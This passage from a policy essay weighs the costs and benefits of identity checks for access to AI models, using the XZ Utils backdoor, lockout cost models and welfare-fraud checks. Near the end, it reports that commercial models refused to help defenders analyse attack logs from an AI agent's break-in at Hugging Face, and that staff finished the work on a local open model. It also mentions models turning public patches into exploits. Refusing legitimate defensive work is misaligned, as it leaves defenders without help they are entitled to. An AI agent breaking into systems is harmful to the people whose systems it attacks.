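Public records can reduce the need for personal connections. Anthropic uses download counts and the age of a GitHub account to award its free subscriptions, and a foundation could confirm anyone who had published a project's releases for two years. But an attacker can build a public record too.

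### The patient impostor of XZ Utils

XZ Utils is compression software that most versions of Linux include. For years a volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it largely alone. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful fixes. Other accounts, probably part of the same operation, complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to share the work. By 2023 Jia Tan was publishing releases.

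In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a hidden backdoor that would have let the attacker run commands on affected servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it in March while investigating why logins took about half a second longer than usual. By then the compromised software had reached mainly test versions and other frequently updated editions of Linux. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

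An honest foundation would probably have vouched for Jia Tan in 2023, because the contributions were real, the releases carried the right signature, and Collin had accepted Jia Tan as a fellow maintainer. Checking the public record more carefully would have revealed mostly good work.

But the deception took more than two years of skilled labour. Fox Tempest's customers could pay $5,000 to $9,000 to get past an identity check and start immediately. Vouching should therefore stop many attackers who want quick results, even if it fails against a patient intelligence service. Such a service could probably get past a passport check as well.

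Jia Tan was also able to put a backdoor into software on millions of servers, which is more dangerous than having access to a better model. A tool like Daybreak Blue would have given them little extra power over that software, although they could have used it to attack other projects.

An AI company would have to stop one impostor from admitting others. If every new member could vouch for five people, an impostor could admit five accomplices, who could admit 25 more, and those 25 could admit another 125. The company would then have 156 bad accounts, including the first. Accepting recommendations only from foundations would prevent this, but it would exclude maintainers whose projects don't belong to one.

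If a company accepted either a passport or a recommendation, an attacker could choose whichever was easier to fake. Requiring both would make deception harder but again shut out pseudonymous maintainers. A reasonable compromise would be to accept a recommendation alone for defensive work on the maintainer's own project, and to require an ID as well for tools that can attack live systems.

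## What a false lockout costs and when a gate is worth it

A gate is worth having if it prevents more harm than it causes. No AI company publishes enough figures for anyone to work this out for its gate, but an example with invented numbers can show which figures matter most.

### The calculation

The total harm from an identity check is the number of honest people refused, times the days each one is locked out, times the harm per day, plus the time everyone spends on the check, including those who pass. The benefit is the number of attackers stopped times the harm each would have done, not counting attackers who get equally good help elsewhere.

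Cost = *ndh* + *Nt*

Benefit = *as*(1 − *u*)*H*

*n* is the number of honest people refused, *d* the days locked out, *h* the harm per day, *N* the number of people checked, and *t* the cost of checking one person. On the benefit side, *a* is the number of attackers who apply, *s* the share the gate stops, *u* the share of those stopped who find an equal substitute, and *H* the harm each attacker would have done with the model.

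In the earlier illustration, 100,000 people applied, and the gate refused 2,997 honest applicants and stopped 60 of 100 attackers. If every appeal takes 60 days, the longest wait Microsoft quoted to WireGuard's developer, the refused honest applicants lose a combined 179,820 days of access. That total falls to 8,991 days if appeals take three days.

Suppose each lost day costs $50 in work, and the check takes five minutes of a person's time at $60 an hour.

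| | 60-day appeals | 3-day appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from lockouts | $8.99 million | $450,000 |
| Time spent on the check | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Total | $9.49 million | $950,000 |

These totals assume that every honest person appeals and wins, but someone who gives up stays locked out for good. The $50 is also only an average. A person who can switch to another model may lose almost nothing, while a company that has built its product on Claude could lose thousands of dollars a day.

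Checking everyone can cause long delays even if the check refuses nobody. In April 2025 the US Social Security Administration began holding benefit claims made by phone for three days to check them for fraud. Government Executive's *DOGE went looking for phone fraud at SSA* (2025) reports that the agency found two probable frauds in more than 110,000 claims, and that retirement claims took 25% longer to process. If every claim was held for the full three days, claimants waited a total of about 165,000 days for each probable fraud found. The hold may also have deterred some fraudsters, but the agency decided to drop it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud* (2025).

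### Why the average misleads

Most of the 2,997 people lose only their own work. But a few may maintain software that millions of people use, and those users can't get a fix while the maintainer is locked out.

Suppose ten of them each maintain a program with 5 million users and, like Microsoft's suspended driver developers, can't publish anything during the lockout. Attackers never use most software flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* counted 495 flaws with first evidence of real attacks in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the flaws published. At that rate, a program with seven published flaws a year has about a 10% chance each year that attackers will use at least one. The chance is probably higher for popular programs, because they are more attractive targets.

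The chance that such a flaw appears during a 60-day lockout is 10% × 60/365, or 1.6%. On average it would appear halfway through, and users would wait another 30 days. If attackers broke into the computers of one in 10,000 users each day and each victim lost $1,000, the damage would be $500,000 a day, or $15 million over the 30 days, which is more than the cost of all the other lockouts combined.

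With ten such maintainers, there is about a 15% chance that at least one of them faces this. In the other 85% of cases, none of them does, and a company looking back would conclude that its lockouts had cost about $9 million.

For these users, a longer lockout raises the chance that a flaw appears and lengthens the wait for a fix, so the expected harm grows with the square of the lockout's length. Cutting the lockout from 60 days to three reduces the expected harm from about $247,000 per maintainer to about $600.

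Maintainers often have little time to fix a flaw before attacks begin. VulnCheck found that for 23% of the flaws it counted, attacks had begun by the day of publication. If open-source maintainers put repaired code online but can't ship a release, the code shows attackers where the flaw is before users have the fix. According to a report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, the model GLM 5.3 turned public Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users into working exploits for roughly $1,000 each.

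An AI company's refusal does less damage than Microsoft's, because the maintainer can still write and publish the fix without the model. If the model would have saved three days of work, users wait three extra days instead of 30, and the expected harm falls to about $25,000 per maintainer. That is still about eight times the $3,000 an average person loses in 60 days.

### The break-even point

Setting the benefit equal to the cost gives the harm that each attacker would have to do for the gate to break even:

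*H* = (*ndh* + *Nt*) / (*as*(1 − *u*))

The table applies this to the example, leaving out the rare disasters involving maintainers.

| Share of attackers stopped | Share of those who find equal help elsewhere | Break-even harm per attacker, 60-day appeals | Break-even harm per attacker, 3-day appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | None | $158,000 | $16,000 |
| 60% | 50% | $316,000 | $32,000 |
| 60% | 90% | $1.58 million | $158,000 |
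| 20% | 50% | $949,000 | $95,000 |
| 20% | 90% | $4.75 million | $475,000 |

A gate prevents only the harm that an attacker could not have done some other way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies the same reasoning to open-weight models using the term "marginal risk", which means the risk a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to estimate *H*. It calculates the risk from a type of cyberattack as the number of attackers, times the attempts each makes, times the chance of success, times the damage. For example, if a criminal makes ten attempts a year, each success does $500,000 of damage, and the AI model raises the chance of success from 5% to 8%, the model adds $150,000 of expected damage a year. If half of the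 blocked attackers find substitutes, a gate against such criminals loses money when appeals take 60 days and is clearly worthwhile when they take three.

Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of attack and estimated that current AI increased the risk in seven, but they advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. Their experts' estimates of how much AI increased the number of attackers, the attempts and the damage varied far more than those of the chance of success, so *H* is likely to be very uncertain.

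More people also find substitutes as time passes. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) assumes that people without access find an adequate substitute at a steady rate *λ* per year, so a share 1 − e^(−*λt*) have one after *t* years. In the paper's illustrative baseline, capable attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, and excluded defenders take 1.43. Six months after a developer restricts a model, 38% of those attackers would have a substitute, compared with only 30% of the defenders.

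Commey compares restricted models with models anyone can download. An identity gate admits most defenders, so the comparison applies only to those it wrongly refuses. Those defenders have a serious problem, because a criminal may already know a reseller and be willing to buy access from one.

### General chat, cybersecurity and biology

A scammer who wants help with a convincing email can use almost any model. If a gate on general chat stops 60 attackers and 95% of them switch to another model, the gate prevents the harm of only three. Honest users can switch too, so the lockouts may do very little harm. But even if they did none, checking everyone would cost $500,000, so the gate would be worth it only if each of those three attackers would have done at least $167,000 of extra harm with the model. Few email scammers are likely to do that much more harm with one particular model than without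 it. Age checks need a separate calculation because they are meant to protect the user.

In cybersecurity, whether a gate is worth having depends on how new the capability is. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a comparison by Britain's AI Security Institute, recent open models perform about as well as closed ones released four to seven months earlier. Suppose 20% of blocked attackers have an equal substitute when a model comes out and 90% have one seven months later. If appeals take three days, the break-even harm rises from $20,000 to $158,000 per attacker over that period. A gate against criminals who would each do $150,000 of extra damage would be well worth having at release but no longer worth having seven months later.

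The average also doesn't account for differences among attackers. If the 60 people the gate stops are mostly amateurs and the 40 who get in include every ransomware group, it prevents much less than 60% of the harm.

Biology differs because a single attack could kill so many people. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considers an AI system that enables another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps plan attacks. Righetti estimates that, without safeguards, the system would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. That means 12,000 more expected deaths a year, which Righetti values at about $100 billion.

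The estimate is very uncertain: the higher figure ranges from 0.15% to 13%, and the median from eleven reviewers was 0.6%. But the gate in the example costs $9.49 million with 60-day appeals, so it would break even by preventing about one ten-thousandth of Righetti's $100 billion in harm. If Righetti's figure were a hundred times too high, preventing about 1% of the harm would still be enough.

Righetti's numbers also imply that an attempt by someone able to make such a virus and avoid being caught would happen only about once every 19 years, even with the AI's help. In most years, everyone a biology gate refused would be honest, but the gate could still be worth having.

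But one company's gate can't prevent the whole $100 billion, because an attacker could go to another developer or download a model. In August 2025, OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that a newer open model, GLM-5.2, was a few months behind closed models on biology and cybersecurity tasks and refused none of the dangerous requests. A gate on biology is therefore most valuable for abilities that no downloadable model has yet.

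Identity checks on people who buy synthetic DNA may matter more than checks on people who use AI models. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. It fell back to 0.4% if developers also kept their models closed and hard to jailbreak, and companies that sell synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders. The customer check happens when someone orders DNA, so it would also catch an attacker who had used a downloaded model.

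### Identity checks on welfare payments

Governments have made the same kind of mistake on a much larger scale. In December 2020 California's unemployment agency hired a consultant to look for fraud in nearly 10 million pandemic claims. The consultant flagged 1.1 million, and the agency stopped paying those claims without warning. To restart payments, people had to prove their identity through a new online service. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *Improving California’s Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022) reports that 600,000 of the flagged claims proved legitimate and that the people who filed them went several weeks without payments.

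The average benefit was about $330 a week. If the payments stopped for four weeks, honest claimants went without roughly $800 million when they needed it. The figure is rough because many of the claims came under a temporary federal programme with its own rates. It is also a poor measure of the harm, because back pay may eventually arrive but doesn't undo an eviction.

The other 500,000 claims weren't all fraudulent either, since some honest people will have given up or already found work. Still, California had good reason to check. LAist (2021) reports that officials had confirmed at least $11.4 billion in fraudulent payments by January 2021. The agency told the California State Auditor it had prevented about $7 billion more. The new identity service also let the agency process over 90% of applications automatically, though it kept out many legitimate applicants.

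The Legislative Analyst's Office argues that the agency should have given people 30 days to prove their identity before it stopped their payments. This would have spared most honest claimants, but another 30 days of payments would have cost about $700 million if all 500,000 unconfirmed claims were fraudulent. One week's notice would have cost at most $165 million, and many people could have completed an online check in that time. The office's earlier *Legislative Oversight of Ongoing Challenges at EDD* (2021) suggested three weeks.

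Other honest claimants lost their benefits because of paperwork. During the pandemic the agency disqualified 3.4 million claims, almost all because it had not received or processed identity documents in time. Its field offices had an average of 450 pounds of unopened mail each, and fewer than 1% of callers reached staff. About 200,000 people appealed, and 78% won. The agency also had Bank of America freeze 344,000 benefit cards without a plan to unfreeze those of honest claimants, according to the California State Auditor.

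Researchers disagree about what a similar check achieved in India. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) studied the introduction of biometric checks in the country's largest welfare programme, which supplies subsidised food. It found that corruption fell, but that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate recipients lost access at some point. In a reply published by Ideas for India, Drèze and colleagues argue the experiment did not show that the biometric check itself reduced food theft.

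### Which measures save most

The table estimates what each measure would save if a company with 60-day appeals adopted it alone. The savings overlap, so they can't be added together.

| Measure | Assumed effect | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Faster appeals | Everyone waits 3 days instead of 60 | $8.5 million |
| A fallback | Each lost day costs $10 instead of $50 | $7.2 million |
| Notice before suspension | A third of those refused fix the problem before losing access | $3.0 million |
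| Priority for widely used projects | Ten maintainers wait 3 days instead of 60 | $2.5 million if they can't publish, $0.3 million if they only lose a model |

Faster appeals save the most and are cheap. Spending an hour reviewing each of the 2,997 cases would cost about $180,000 at $60 an hour. But the company pays the reviewers while the savings go to the people it locked out, so it has little financial reason to hire enough reviewers. Commey describes a similar problem with restricted models, whose developers may keep the profits from restricting access without bearing the losses when this prevents defensive work.

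Quick reviews could also let some attackers back in. If six of the 60 fooled a reviewer and half of those six had no substitute, criminals of the kind described above would do $450,000 of extra damage, far less than the $8.5 million saved. A slower review makes sense for the most dangerous biology tools, where even one such mistake could outweigh the savings.

A fallback helps most when the appeal has to be slow. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) recommends a fallback much like OpenAI's and Anthropic's, in which people without approval lose help only with dual-use requests.

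Defenders can also prepare their own fallback. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Commey recounts that its staff tried to use commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis by running the model GLM-5.2 on their own machines. The refusals were due to the material rather than anyone's identity, but a defender who failed an identity check would need the same kind of backup.

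*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recommends keeping a copy of a model's weights and the equipment to run it, in case governments restrict downloads. This is realistic for a company but less so for a volunteer, since the developer of Kimi K3 recommends at least 64 AI chips to run it. A volunteer would have to use a smaller model.

Notice helps only existing users, and attackers can use the extra time as well.

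Priority for widely used projects comes last in the table because it affects only ten people, but it saves the most per case. Each of those ten reviews saves about $26,000 even if the maintainer has only lost access to a model, compared with less than $3,000 for an average review. A company with too few reviewers should therefore start with these maintainers, many of whom it could identify from public download figures.

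With three-day appeals and a good fallback, all the lockouts would cost only about $90,000. The $500,000 spent on checking everyone would then be the largest cost, and the company could reduce it by checking fewer people. If only 10,000 of the 100,000 users wanted the dangerous capability, and all the attackers were among them, checking just those users would cost $50,000 and stop the same 60 attackers.
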